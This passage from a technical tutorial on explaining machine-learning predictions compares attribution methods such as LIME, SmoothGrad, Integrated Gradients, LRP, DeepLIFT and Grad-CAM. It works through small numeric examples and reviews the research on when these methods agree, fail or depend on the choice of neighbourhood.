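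| LIME | Some features set to 0, exponential weights | Squared error | (3, 2) to (4, 3) |
| Kernel SHAP | Some features set to 0, Shapley weights | Squared error | (3, 2) |
| Occlusion | One feature set to 0 at a time | Squared error on the drop in output | (4, 3) |

Occlusion fits the framework less well than the other methods it covers, because Han and colleagues have its simple model approximate the drop in output, f(x) − f(x_ξ), whereas under the framework's definition it should approximate f itself. Methods that pass relevance backwards through a network, such as DeepLIFT, fall outside the framework.

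### Adding noise to the input

SmoothGrad is the easiest case to derive. Let the simple model be linear with weights w, so that its gradient is w everywhere. Over n noisy copies of the input, the gradient-matching loss is

(1/n) · Σₖ ‖∇f(x + ξₖ) − w‖²

The vector with the smallest average squared distance to a set of vectors is their mean, so the best weights are

w = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + ξₖ)

which is the SmoothGrad formula. As σ shrinks to 0, every noisy copy approaches x and the average becomes the plain gradient.

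C-LIME reaches the same weights from the model's outputs alone. In the two-feature example, the output at a noisy copy is

f(2 + ξ₁, 1 + ξ₂) = 5 + 2ξ₁ + 3ξ₂ + ξ₁ξ₂

The product ξ₁ξ₂ is uncorrelated with ξ₁ and with ξ₂, so a regression on the noise leaves it in the residual and returns the coefficients 2 and 3.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that this agreement holds in general when both methods use the same normal noise and enough samples. The regression weight for feature i is cov(ξᵢ, f(x + ξ))/σ². Stein's lemma shows that this covariance equals σ² times the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ for normal noise, so the weight is the average derivative.

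The agreement between SmoothGrad and C-LIME depends on the noise being normal. For f(x) = x³ at x = 0, normal noise gives a slope of 3σ² under either loss, but noise spread evenly between −1 and 1 gives 1 under gradient matching and 0.6 under squared error. The theorem also requires that f have no jumps, a condition Agarwal and colleagues do not state. For a decision forest, which has jumps, SmoothGrad returns zero, while C-LIME still returns the slope of the best-fitting line.

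The amount of noise can change the attributions a lot. The one-feature network from the first section, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), has a gradient of 0 at x = 2. With σ = 1, about 16% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad and C-LIME both return about 0.16. More noise also makes attributions change less from one input to the next. Agarwal and colleagues show that the rate of change is at most a constant times the model's largest gradient divided by σ.

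### Scaling the input towards zero

Integrated Gradients with a zero reference multiplies the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1. The simple model now takes the factors as its inputs, one per feature. By the chain rule, the derivative of f with respect to the factor on feature i is xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. The best weight for feature i is the average of this derivative over the neighbourhood, which is the integral that defines the method.

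For the two-feature model, the derivatives are 2(1 + ξ) and 1 + 2ξ. If ξ runs from a to 1, its average is (1 + a)/2 and the result is (3 + a, 2 + a). Integrated Gradients sets a = 0 and gives (3, 2). As a rises to 1, the result approaches (4, 3), which is gradient times input. Each value of a between 0 and 1 also gives a legitimate explanation, which covers only part of the path to zero.

All features must share one factor. If a separate factor were drawn for each feature, the attributions for the model x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) would be (1/2, 1/3) instead of the (2/3, 1/3) that Integrated Gradients gives, and they would no longer add up to the model's output.

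### Switching features off

LIME fits its linear model by weighted squared error. With the weight exp(−D²/σ²) from the first section, D² is the number of features removed, so each removal multiplies the weight by exp(−1/σ²). Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, show that this weighting is equivalent to keeping each feature independently with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²))

Because the switches are now independent, each coefficient is the average effect of switching that feature on. In the example, feature 1 adds 2 when feature 2 is off and 4 when it is on, for an average of 2(1 − p) + 4p = 2 + 2p. Feature 2 adds 1 when feature 1 is off and 3 when it is on, for an average of 1 + 2p.

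This explains the range of LIME results in the first section. A very wide kernel has p = 1/2 and gives (3, 2). With a very narrow kernel, p is close to 1, so the other feature is almost always present and LIME gives (4, 3), the same as occlusion.

LIME's explanation never approaches the gradient's (2, 3), however narrow the kernel becomes. Even the closest altered inputs have one feature removed completely, so they don't show how the model responds to a small change. Tan and colleagues measured this on photographs and found that LIME's typical sample is about 0.7 times as far from the original photograph as an all-zero image is.

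These numbers are for a version of LIME that fits an intercept and does not penalize large coefficients. Han and colleagues omit the intercept from their formulas, which forces the simple model to output 0 when every feature is off. The coefficients then move from about (2.67, 1.67) to (3, 2) as the kernel narrows, and the link with occlusion disappears.

### Choosing LIME's kernel width

The kernel width determines p, and an altered input with d features is missing d(1 − p) of them on average. For a 20-word message, that is about 10 words with a very wide kernel and about one with σ = 0.58. Someone who wants to know how a classifier would react to small edits needs the narrower kernel.

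Changing the kernel width can even reverse the sign of an attribution, as *BayLIME* (2020) warns. For the model 2x₁ − 3x₁x₂ at (1, 1), feature 1's attribution is 2 − 3p, which is +0.5 for a very wide kernel and −1 for a very narrow one.

Researchers disagree about whether the default settings are wide or narrow. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) finds that with 10 to 25 features, all the default kernel settings in LIME's popular software behave almost like an infinitely wide kernel. The result is then close to the Banzhaf value, which is the equally weighted average of what a feature adds to each set of the other features. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), each feature's Banzhaf value is 1/4, while its Shapley value is 1/3.

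Tan and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the default for images. They calculate that an image with one of its 20 patches removed has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and one with half removed has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. These weights are so small that LIME's penalty on large coefficients dominates the fit and pushes the attributions towards zero.

The conflict comes mostly from how the two papers measure distance. Tan and colleagues count removed patches, while *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* uses cosine distance, which never exceeds 1. Under the cosine formula, the same two images have weights of about 0.997 and 0.71. Tan and colleagues also treat the default of 0.25 as σ, while the other paper treats it as σ², but this matters much less. Readers therefore need the distance formula to interpret a reported kernel width.

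For tables with n columns, the default width is ¾√n. A width above 1 isn't necessarily large, because distances also grow with the number of columns. With 20 columns, the default is about 3.4, and two random rows of independent, standardised values are typically about 6 apart. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) overlooks this when it objects that the default cannot count as local because it is greater than 1.

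Several researchers have tried to choose the kernel width automatically. *OptiLIME* (2020) found that on a toy dataset, narrower kernels fitted the model better but gave less stable explanations, and it proposes searching for a good compromise between the two. No criterion is generally accepted. *Regional Explanations* (2026) says this is because nobody knows the true local importance against which to judge a width.

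Fit and stability are useful checks, but a line can fit well and stably over changes the user doesn't care about, so the width has to come from the end task. If an engineer knows that income entries are usually wrong by less than £500, she should add noise of about that size to income. When many features change at once, she also has to account for their number, because normal noise with standard deviation σ on each of d features moves the input by about σ√d in total. This is probably why Tan and colleagues found their explanations most accurate at distances larger than σ.

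### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues prove what they call a no free lunch theorem for explanation methods. Let d(f, G) be the largest loss, over all inputs, of the simple model that keeps this largest loss as small as possible:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [max over all inputs of ℓ]

The quantity d(f, G) is zero if f is itself a simple model. By the theorem, however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood of x, its largest loss in some other neighbourhood of x is at least d(f, G).

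The second neighbourhood in the proof is the straight line from x to the input where, of all inputs, the explanation's loss is largest. That loss is at least d(f, G), because d(f, G) is the smallest maximum loss that any simple model can have.

Suppose that both features of the two-feature model range from 0 to 4 and that the loss is the absolute error. The best single plane over this square is wrong by 4 at the corners. The gradient at (2, 1) is (2, 3), which defines the plane 5 + 2(x₁ − 2) + 3(x₂ − 1). The error of this plane is (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 1), which is 6 at (4, 4), so the gradient explains the model badly when the neighbourhood is the line from (2, 1) to (4, 4).

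The theorem doesn't limit how far the second neighbourhood extends, and the worst input might describe an applicant who could never exist. Close to (2, 1), the gradient's plane is wrong by at most r²/2 at distance r, which is 0.02 for a change of size 0.2. The plane's failure at (4, 4) doesn't matter to an engineer concerned with changes of that size. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show a conflict between the neighbourhoods people care about.

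They can conflict, however. The engineer's small errors call for (2, 3) and the manager's comparison with a customer at (0, 0) calls for (3, 2), which reverses the ranking. This example supports Han and colleagues' conclusion that it is futile to look for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood. They add that naming the neighbourhood determines the best explanation, but this is true only once the user has also chosen the loss and the class of simple models. For x³ with uniform noise, the two losses gave slopes of 1 and 0.6 in the same neighbourhood.

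A richer class G of simple models makes d(f, G) smaller. HF-LIME, for example, replaces LIME's linear model with a non-linear one. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* tests it at six kernel widths and reports an average error 64.8% below LIME's. However, a non-linear model can't be reduced to one number per feature, as a linear model can.

### Recovering a model that is already simple

The theorem doesn't apply when f belongs to the class of simple models, since one explanation can then be exact everywhere. Han and colleagues use this case to choose between methods. They say a method performs model recovery if, for some setting of its noise, it returns f whenever f is in the class. They treat this as a sanity check and recommend methods that pass it for the given type of input.

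For the linear model 2x₁ + 3x₂ at (2, 1), the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the model's weights, (2, 3). The other five methods return each weight times the feature's value, (4, 3), so they fail the check.

These methods fail to recover the weights of a linear model because their loss functions compare f(x_ξ) with g(ξ). The simple model g takes the switches or scaling factors ξ as its inputs, while f takes the altered features x_ξ. Replacing g(ξ) with g(x_ξ) lets the methods recover the weights. This change removes the multiplication by the input, so gradient times input becomes the plain gradient, and Integrated Gradients becomes an average gradient along the path.

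For continuous features, Han and colleagues recommend the three methods that add noise, or the modified versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. They advise against LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion, even after modification, because switching a feature fully on or off doesn't test the values in between. They use a model built from sine functions as an example. The function sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, but it reaches 1 halfway between them and has a slope of −π at x = 1. Switching x on or off always gives an output of 0, so LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion would fail to find the sine's frequency even if the simple model were also a sine function.

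Ordinary Integrated Gradients also returns 0 for this model, because it satisfies completeness. Dropping the multiplication makes no difference at x = 1. The modified method samples the values in between, so it could recover the frequency, but only if the user fits a sine function. If the user fits the usual linear model, the gradient and SmoothGrad with a little noise are safer for learning how the output responds near x.

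Small noise makes no sense for binary features, such as the presence or absence of a word, and Han and colleagues recommend LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion for them. These methods multiply each feature by 0 or 1, which switches it off or leaves it unchanged. If the model is linear, they recover the weight of every word in the message, because switching off a feature whose value is 1 changes the output by its weight. They can't recover the weight of a missing word, because its feature is already 0 and stays 0 when multiplied. Finding which added word would get a message through a spam filter therefore requires switching absent words on as well.

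Other discrete features, such as the number of children in a household, suit neither group. Suppose a model outputs 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. Switching from 4 children to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so the feature wrongly appears to have no effect. Han and colleagues find none of the eight methods suitable for such features and suggest using the framework to design a new one. It could draw from all the possible values, for example.

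### An objection to the recovery test

A method that returns each weight times its input fails only for some end tasks. For 2x₁ + 3x₂ at (2, 1), it returns (4, 3). These values are exactly how much the output falls when the corresponding feature is set to zero, and they add up to the output of 7. The manager who wants to divide a score among its causes needs these values, and the recommended modification would remove them.

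Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, use a different idea of recovery. For additive models, which are sums of one-feature functions, SHAP with marginal removal returns the value of each function minus its average over the data. The paper describes additive models as the prime example of a class on which SHAP should count as successful, although it returns no weights.

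Model recovery is therefore best treated as a test of explanations that people will use to predict the model's output at new feature values. It doesn't show how a method behaves on complex models, and people usually want an explanation because the model is complex.

### Three experiments

Han and colleagues tested their framework on two datasets. One, from the World Health Organization, has 2,938 records of countries' health and economic conditions between 2000 and 2015, with 20 features for predicting life expectancy. The other has 9,871 applications for home equity credit, with 24 features for predicting whether the applicant would avoid falling 90 days behind on payments. For each dataset, they trained one linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks, then explained 100 randomly chosen test cases.

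The first experiment compared the standard software for seven of the methods with versions of the same methods built from the framework. Each standard implementation generally matched its own counterpart most closely, which confirms that the algebra holds in working code.

In the second, they explained the regression models, whose weights they knew. The gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the weights, and the other methods recovered the weights times the inputs. The formulas guarantee this outcome for a linear model.

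The third experiment compared how well the methods identify unimportant features. The researchers altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. A smaller change was better. When they set the features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added normal noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A similar test on the highest-ranked features gave consistent results.

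In the two-feature model, for example, the gradient, (2, 3), ranks feature 2 higher, and Integrated Gradients, (3, 2), ranks feature 1 higher. A test that sets each feature to zero in turn favours Integrated Gradients, because the output changes by 4 for feature 1 and by 3 for feature 2. A test that adds 0.1 to each feature in turn favours the gradient, because the output changes by 0.2 for feature 1 and by 0.3 for feature 2. Anyone who publishes a benchmark of explanation methods can therefore determine which method scores best by choosing how to alter the inputs.

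Han and colleagues say this experiment illustrates the no free lunch theorem, but the same reversal occurs for the linear model 2x₁ + 3x₂, to which the theorem doesn't apply. They also report consistent results across their models, including the linear regression. The experiment therefore mostly reflects the difference between a weight and a weight times an input.

The neural networks may also have been close to linear. Linear regression's test error for life expectancy was only about 19% higher than the three-layer network's, and logistic regression was 74% accurate on the credit task, compared with 75% for the networks. The results don't show how the methods compare on strongly curved models.

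### Reporting the neighbourhood with the explanation

People usually report an attribution without saying where it holds. Günther and colleagues show how much this omission can matter. They start with all the models a user considers possible, keep those that match the prediction at x, and then keep only those that also match the explanation. They call the explanation informative if the last step leaves a less complex set of models, measured by how well the set can fit random labels.

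By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable and has bounded outputs, because altering any such model only in a tiny region around x can change its gradient at x. The same is true if the user knows that the model stays within a small distance of a straight line. For example, f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of x, but its gradient ranges from −9 to 11.

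A wider neighbourhood helps in this case. With σ = 0.01, SmoothGrad averages over many ripples and, given enough samples, returns almost exactly 1. This is the right answer for an applicant considering a change of 0.1, but an engineer studying errors of 0.0001 should use the plain gradient, because the ripples determine the response at that scale.

As a remedy, Günther and colleagues propose reporting the gradient with a radius r and a limit δ on how fast the gradient changes within that distance of x. They prove that a gradient with this guarantee is informative even when the user otherwise knows only that the model's gradients are bounded. It follows that, within this radius, the output differs from the straight-line prediction by at most δr²/2. For the two-feature model, δ is 1 everywhere, so a bank could report the gradient (2, 3) with a radius of 0.5 and a maximum error of 0.125.

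Their standard measures what an explanation reveals about the model away from x, so a gradient that fails it still gives the correct slope at x. The guarantee is also hard to provide for a large network because the bank probably doesn't know its curvature. An easier alternative, in line with advice from Han and colleagues, is to hold back some altered inputs when fitting the simple model and report its error on them. In the two-feature example, normal noise with σ = 0.1 gives a typical error of 0.01, and σ = 1 gives a typical error of 1. Unlike a guaranteed δ, this average can miss a sharp change in a rarely sampled part of the neighbourhood.

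## Using methods that pass relevance backwards through a network

The framework in the previous section uses only the model's outputs and gradients at altered inputs. Another family of methods runs the network on the input, then passes a score back from the output layer by layer, with a fixed rule that determines how much of each unit's score goes to each unit below it. One backward pass scores every pixel of an image, whereas occlusion needs a separate run for each pixel or patch. The maps often look cleaner than gradient maps, but some of them hardly change when the user asks about a different class.

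### The rules on a small network

Consider a network with two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the output f = 2h₁ − h₂. For the input (2, 1), the hidden units have the values 3 and 1, the output is 5, and the gradient is (1, 3).

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output's value, 5, as the output unit's relevance. It then divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. If unit i has the value aᵢ and feeds unit j with weight wⱼᵢ, its contribution is zⱼᵢ = wⱼᵢaᵢ, and its relevance is

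Rᵢ = Σⱼ zⱼᵢ / (Σₖ zⱼₖ + bⱼ) · Rⱼ

where bⱼ is unit j's bias. Software adds a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, hence the name ε-LRP.

In the example, h₁ and h₂ have relevances of 6 and −1, which are their contributions to the output. Features 1 and 2 contribute 2 and 1 to h₁, so they receive 4 and 2 from its relevance. They contribute 2 and −1 to h₂, so they receive −2 and 1 from its relevance. Feature 1 therefore has a total relevance of 4 − 2 = 2, and feature 2 has 2 + 1 = 3.

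DeepLIFT compares the network's run on the input x with its run on a reference input r, and passes the differences back. Its Rescale rule starts with f(x) − f(r) and divides each unit's relevance among the unit's inputs in proportion to how much their contributions differ between the two runs. If the reference is (0, 0), every unit is zero in the reference run, so the result is again (2, 3). A variant, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative differences separately.

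The z⁺ rule passes relevance only along positive contributions. Deep Taylor Decomposition uses it for layers that follow a ReLU. In the example, h₁ receives all 5 units of relevance and splits them 2 to 1, which gives (3.33, 1.67) and reverses the ranking. LRP-αβ generalizes the z⁺ rule by weighting positive and negative contributions separately, and is the same as the z⁺ rule when α = 1 and β = 0.

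Guided backpropagation passes back a gradient, but sets it to zero at any ReLU where the unit was inactive or the gradient arriving from above is negative. Here the gradients arriving at the hidden units are 2 and −1. The method discards the −1 and returns (2, 2). An older method, DeconvNet, discards negative gradients without checking whether the unit was active.

Grad-CAM stops at a convolutional layer, usually a late one. Such a layer consists of channels, each of which responds to some pattern at every location in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all locations in channel k to get a weight αₖ, then computes

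map(location) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(location))

where Aₖ is the channel's activation. Suppose two channels have weights 0.5 and −1, and their activations at two locations are (4, 0) and (1, 3). The weighted sums are 1 and −3, so the map is (1, 0). These maps are coarse. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, have only 7 × 7 locations.

### When the methods coincide

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) showed in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that ε-LRP and DeepLIFT are closer to gradients than their descriptions suggest. An ordinary gradient multiplies the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear units along each path from input to output, then adds up the products. ε-LRP and DeepLIFT do the same but replace each slope with a different number. Below, σ is the unit's nonlinear function, z is its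 total input and z̄ is its total input in the reference run.

| Method | Number used for each nonlinear unit | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | σ′(z) | xᵢ |
| ε-LRP | σ(z) / z | xᵢ |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | [σ(z) − σ(z̄)] / (z − z̄) | xᵢ − rᵢ |

For a ReLU, σ(z)/z is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not, which is the same as its slope. ε-LRP is therefore the same as gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs. If the network has no biases and σ(0) = 0, a zero reference makes every z̄ zero, so ε-LRP is the same as DeepLIFT with that reference.

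A ReLU network without biases satisfies both conditions, and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference then gives the same attributions as the other three methods. Scaling the input by a positive factor scales every unit by the same factor, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input. All four methods therefore give (2, 3) in the example. Most trained networks have biases, which make the attributions from DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients differ from those of the other two methods.

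Other nonlinear units can make ε-LRP unusable. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 when its input is 0.01, so σ(z)/z is about 50, while the slope at that input is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP concentrated its attributions on a few features in networks built from such units.

DeepLIFT generally came close to Integrated Gradients in the experiments and needs far less computation. The exception was a text model that multiplies units together. For example, the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) outputs 2 at (3, 1). If DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative for the product, it gives attributions of (2, 2), which add up to twice the output. Integrated Gradients gives (4/3, 2/3), which add up to the output.

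Ancona and colleagues also asked when attributions correctly predict the effect of removing several features together. In their definition, a method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, the attributions add up to the drop in output from setting all n to zero. Occlusion always satisfies this for n = 1, and Integrated Gradients satisfies it when n is the total number of features. None of the methods they compared satisfies it for every n unless the model behaves linearly, in which case all the methods give the same attributions.

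### Why function approximation does not cover these methods

Local function approximation satisfies implementation invariance, so networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. DeepLIFT does not, as two small networks show:

- Network A: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Networks A and B give the same output for every input. Both output 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0). But DeepLIFT returns (1.5, −0.5) for Network A and (2, −1) for Network B. Network A subtracts 1 in the output unit, which makes DeepLIFT halve the effect of both features. Network B subtracts 1 in feature 1's own hidden unit, so DeepLIFT reduces only the effect of feature 1. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks.

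Guided backpropagation can even assign relevance to a feature that has no effect on the output. For non-negative inputs, the networks ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂) both equal x₁. At (1, 1), guided backpropagation returns (1, 0) for the first network and (1, 1) for the second, because it discards the negative gradient that would have cancelled the positive one for feature 2.

Han and colleagues exclude DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and LRP from their framework for this reason. Excluding all of LRP is too broad, because the ε-LRP variant equals gradient times input in a ReLU network, and their framework includes gradient times input. ε-LRP gives (3, −1) for both Network A and Network B.

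They exclude Grad-CAM, arguing that some methods based on gradients of class scores produce attributions independent of the model. Presumably, they are concerned that adding the same function of the input to every class score changes the gradients but not the predicted probabilities. This problem applies equally to the plain gradient of a class score. An obstacle more specific to Grad-CAM is that it scores locations in a hidden layer, so its map depends on which layer the user picks.

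An engineer studying how a particular network arrives at its output might accept attributions that depend on how the network is built. Such attributions are harder to defend to a loan applicant, because a bank could change her explanation by rewriting the network without changing any decision.

### Fourteen methods as ways of allotting effects

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) offers an account that includes the backward methods. It expands the model as a Taylor series around the reference input. Each term is a constant times powers of the features' distances from their reference values. A term with one feature is an independent effect of that feature, and a term with several features is an interaction effect. The terms that involve exactly the features in a set S add up to the functional ANOVA term for S under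 reference removal, so the series is a finer breakdown of the same output.

Each method is then a rule for dividing the terms among the inputs. For example, the Shapley value splits a term equally among the inputs that appear in it, while Integrated Gradients splits it in proportion to their exponents.

Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful allotment:

1. The attributions should cover almost all of the series and leave only a negligible remainder.
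2. No feature should receive any part of a term that does not involve it.
3. The shares of each term should add up to exactly that term.

| Result | Methods |
|---|---|
| Meet all three | Shapley value, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale, DeepLIFT RevealCancel, Deep SHAP |
| Break the first | Gradient times input, ε-LRP, Grad-CAM |
| Break the second | LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor |
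| Break the third | Occlusion of single features, PredDiff |
| Break the second and third | Occlusion of patches |

Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs, and Deep SHAP uses Shapley values to divide relevance at each layer.

The hidden unit h₂ from the small network shows the fault in Deep Taylor. The value of h₂ is 2 − 1 = 1, where feature 1 contributes 2 and feature 2 contributes −1. Deep Taylor assigns 1 to feature 1 and 0 to feature 2, so it subtracts feature 2's negative effect from feature 1's share.

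The verdict on gradient times input looks wrong. Deng and colleagues define the terms with derivatives at the reference, but their theorem for this method uses the derivative at x. With a zero reference, the first-order terms of x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ at (2, 1) are 2 and 1, while gradient times input gives 4 and 3. With this reference, the method credits a feature with each term multiplied by the feature's exponent in that term. It therefore includes every interaction, but it gives each feature the full 2 units of the product, which breaks the third principle.

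The theorems behind the results for most of the backward methods cover only one layer at a time. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) also proves that DeepLIFT Rescale matches Integrated Gradients within a layer, but the two can differ across a whole network. DeepLIFT gave Networks A and B different attributions even though they compute the same function. Any rule that allots only the effects of the whole function would give both networks the same attributions.

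Deng and colleagues checked their formulas on second-order polynomials and a small sigmoid network, and the average errors stayed below 3%. The seven methods they tested did not include LRP, Deep Taylor, DeepLIFT or Deep SHAP. They caution that meeting the three principles does not make a method ideal. The account is most useful for showing where a method's credit comes from, and it is best supported for methods that use only the function's values or gradients.

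### Maps that look the same for every class

Suppose the small network has a second output for another class, h₁ − 2h₂, which equals 1 at (2, 1).

| Method | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 3) | (−1, 3) |
| ε-LRP and DeepLIFT | (2, 3) | (−2, 3) |
| z⁺ rule | (3.33, 1.67) | (0.67, 0.33) |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |

Feature 1 raises the first score and lowers the second. The gradient, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT show this, but the other two methods produce maps for the two classes that differ only in scale. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, so a user would see the same picture for both classes.

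*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why guided backpropagation behaves this way in image networks. The analysis starts with one convolutional layer followed by a dense layer, both with random weights. A convolutional filter is active on an image patch if its weights correlate positively with the patch. The active filters differ from one another, but their average points in the direction of the patch. Guided backpropagation adds up these filters using only positive coefficients, so the patch reappears whichever class the user chose. The ordinary gradient uses both positive and negative coefficients, so the filters cancel and leave noise.

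The reconstruction needs many filters relative to their size. For filters covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, in the order of 1,000 are enough to keep the error below 0.1. Nie and colleagues got a clearer picture from 64 convolutional filters than from 70,000 hidden units that each took the whole image as input.

The argument is less rigorous for trained networks, whose filters pass some patches, such as those with edges, and block others. Nie and colleagues argue that the reconstruction becomes partial but still doesn't depend on the class. They show that two randomly picked units in VGG-16, another common image network, have similar histograms of weights, but this does not establish that the individual weights match. Their experiments are better evidence. Over 10,000 images, switching between two random classes changed the gradient map much more than the guided one. When a tiny alteration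 made the network misclassify a panda as a busby, the gradient map changed markedly while the guided map barely changed.

### How later layers lose their influence

The z⁺ rule fails for a different reason, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf identified in *When Explanations Lie* (2019). Each backward step multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices usually approaches a matrix of rank one. Multiplying any vector by a rank-one matrix gives a result in the same direction, so the map at the input keeps the same pattern whatever the last layers contribute.

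Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 2/3 of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 1/3 to the other. Starting with all the relevance on the first unit gives (0.667, 0.333) after one layer, and starting with it on the second gives (0.333, 0.667). After five layers, the two results are about (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502), so the choice of starting unit has almost no effect.

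Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network on 200 images. They started the backward pass from pairs of random relevance vectors and measured how closely the results aligned. Most of the modified rules, including LRP-αβ with its usual settings, reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Even in the six-layer network, the z⁺ rule's similarity was within a millionth of 1. The rule behind ε-LRP did not converge, as expected of a rule equivalent to gradient times input. DeepLIFT did not converge either, because its rule mixes positive and negative relevance, but it did when Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing.

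Sarpong and Commey list modified backpropagation rules as a cause of failure in weight-randomisation tests, which check whether a map changes when someone scrambles the network's weights. Those exceptions show that modifying the rule isn't enough to cause the failure. Discarding negative values is the more likely cause.

One popular remedy uses ε-LRP for the final dense layers and LRP-αβ for the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, this made the maps depend on the later layers, but mainly in how bright whole areas were. The detail inside those areas stayed the same. The remedy did not stop the convergence on ResNet-50.

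The failure may be harmless when only low-level features matter. Sixt and colleagues give the example of Alzheimer's brain scans, where local features predict the diagnosis and the image contains no competing object. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that these maps represent the input information used in a decision and do not score the inputs. If so, a map might help a user notice that a classifier uses a watermark, but not measure how much the watermark raised one class's score.

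### Rules for transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, contain two operations that the original rules handle badly. One is attention, which multiplies a value taken from each word by a weight that also depends on the words. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, the product is 2, but gradient times input gives 2 to each factor, for a total of 4. A rule can restore the total by treating the weight as a constant, but then the words get no credit for their effect on the weight. A rule can also split the product equally between the two factors.

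The second operation is normalisation, which divides a layer's values by their overall size. Doubling all the values leaves the result unchanged, so gradient times input adds up to zero across those values, whatever the output. Treating the divisor as a constant avoids this.

Early adaptations covered only part of the network. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to score attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention, but did not pass relevance all the way back to the input words. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of a 2022 extension applied LRP rules inside the attention blocks but skipped the dense blocks between them. An identity rule fills part of this gap by passing relevance unchanged through each activation function. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating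 Important Information* (2024) keeps only the relevance that flows through heads it identifies as important, so its maps depend on both that selection and the propagation rule.

AttnLRP (2024) also has rules for the attention and normalisation layers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the efficient form of AttnLRP to forecasting models. This form multiplies the input by a gradient computed with modified backward rules at the attention layers, normalisation layers and nonlinear units. It extends the approach of Ancona and colleagues to more kinds of layer and needs only one backward pass.

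*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to reduce the work of writing rules for each new architecture. Its method, DynamicLRP, passes relevance back through the graph of elementary operations that machine learning software already records for computing gradients. Each operation generally passes relevance on only after receiving all of it from later operations. Transformers also receive information about each word's position, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that explaining them requires attributing relevance to position, which earlier methods left out.

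LRP can preserve the total relevance and still give individual words the wrong share. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) studies how its results can differ from those of leave-one-out, which is occlusion applied to one word at a time. For a 20-word message, one extra run shows how a classifier would score the message without a particular word, and 20 runs cover every word. Backward rules save more time on long documents and large images, where a user could still check the relevance map by removing a few of the highest-scoring words or patches and seeing whether the output changes as expected.

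## Explaining with training examples, internal components or counterfactuals

The methods so far attribute a model's output to features of the input. An engineer at the bank might instead want to know which past loans led the model to refuse such applicants, or which part of the network is responsible for the refusal. Data attribution addresses the first question and component attribution the second. The two were developed in separate research communities with different vocabularies. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that feature, data and component attribution use the same techniques and differ mainly in what they attribute the output to.

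### Three techniques and three targets

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Internal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Activation patching |
| Gradient | Gradient times input | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The first column holds methods from earlier sections.

Leave-one-out retraining deletes one training example, trains the model again and records how the prediction changes. Influence functions estimate that change without retraining. Datamodels are regressions fitted to the outputs of many models, each trained on a random subset of the data. They predict a model's output from which examples were in its subset, and each coefficient is one example's influence.

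Activation patching runs the model on one input but replaces the output of a component, such as a neuron, an attention head or a layer, with the value it had on a second input. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect of that replacement. COAR scores each component so that the sum of the scores for a set of components predicts the effect of removing that set.

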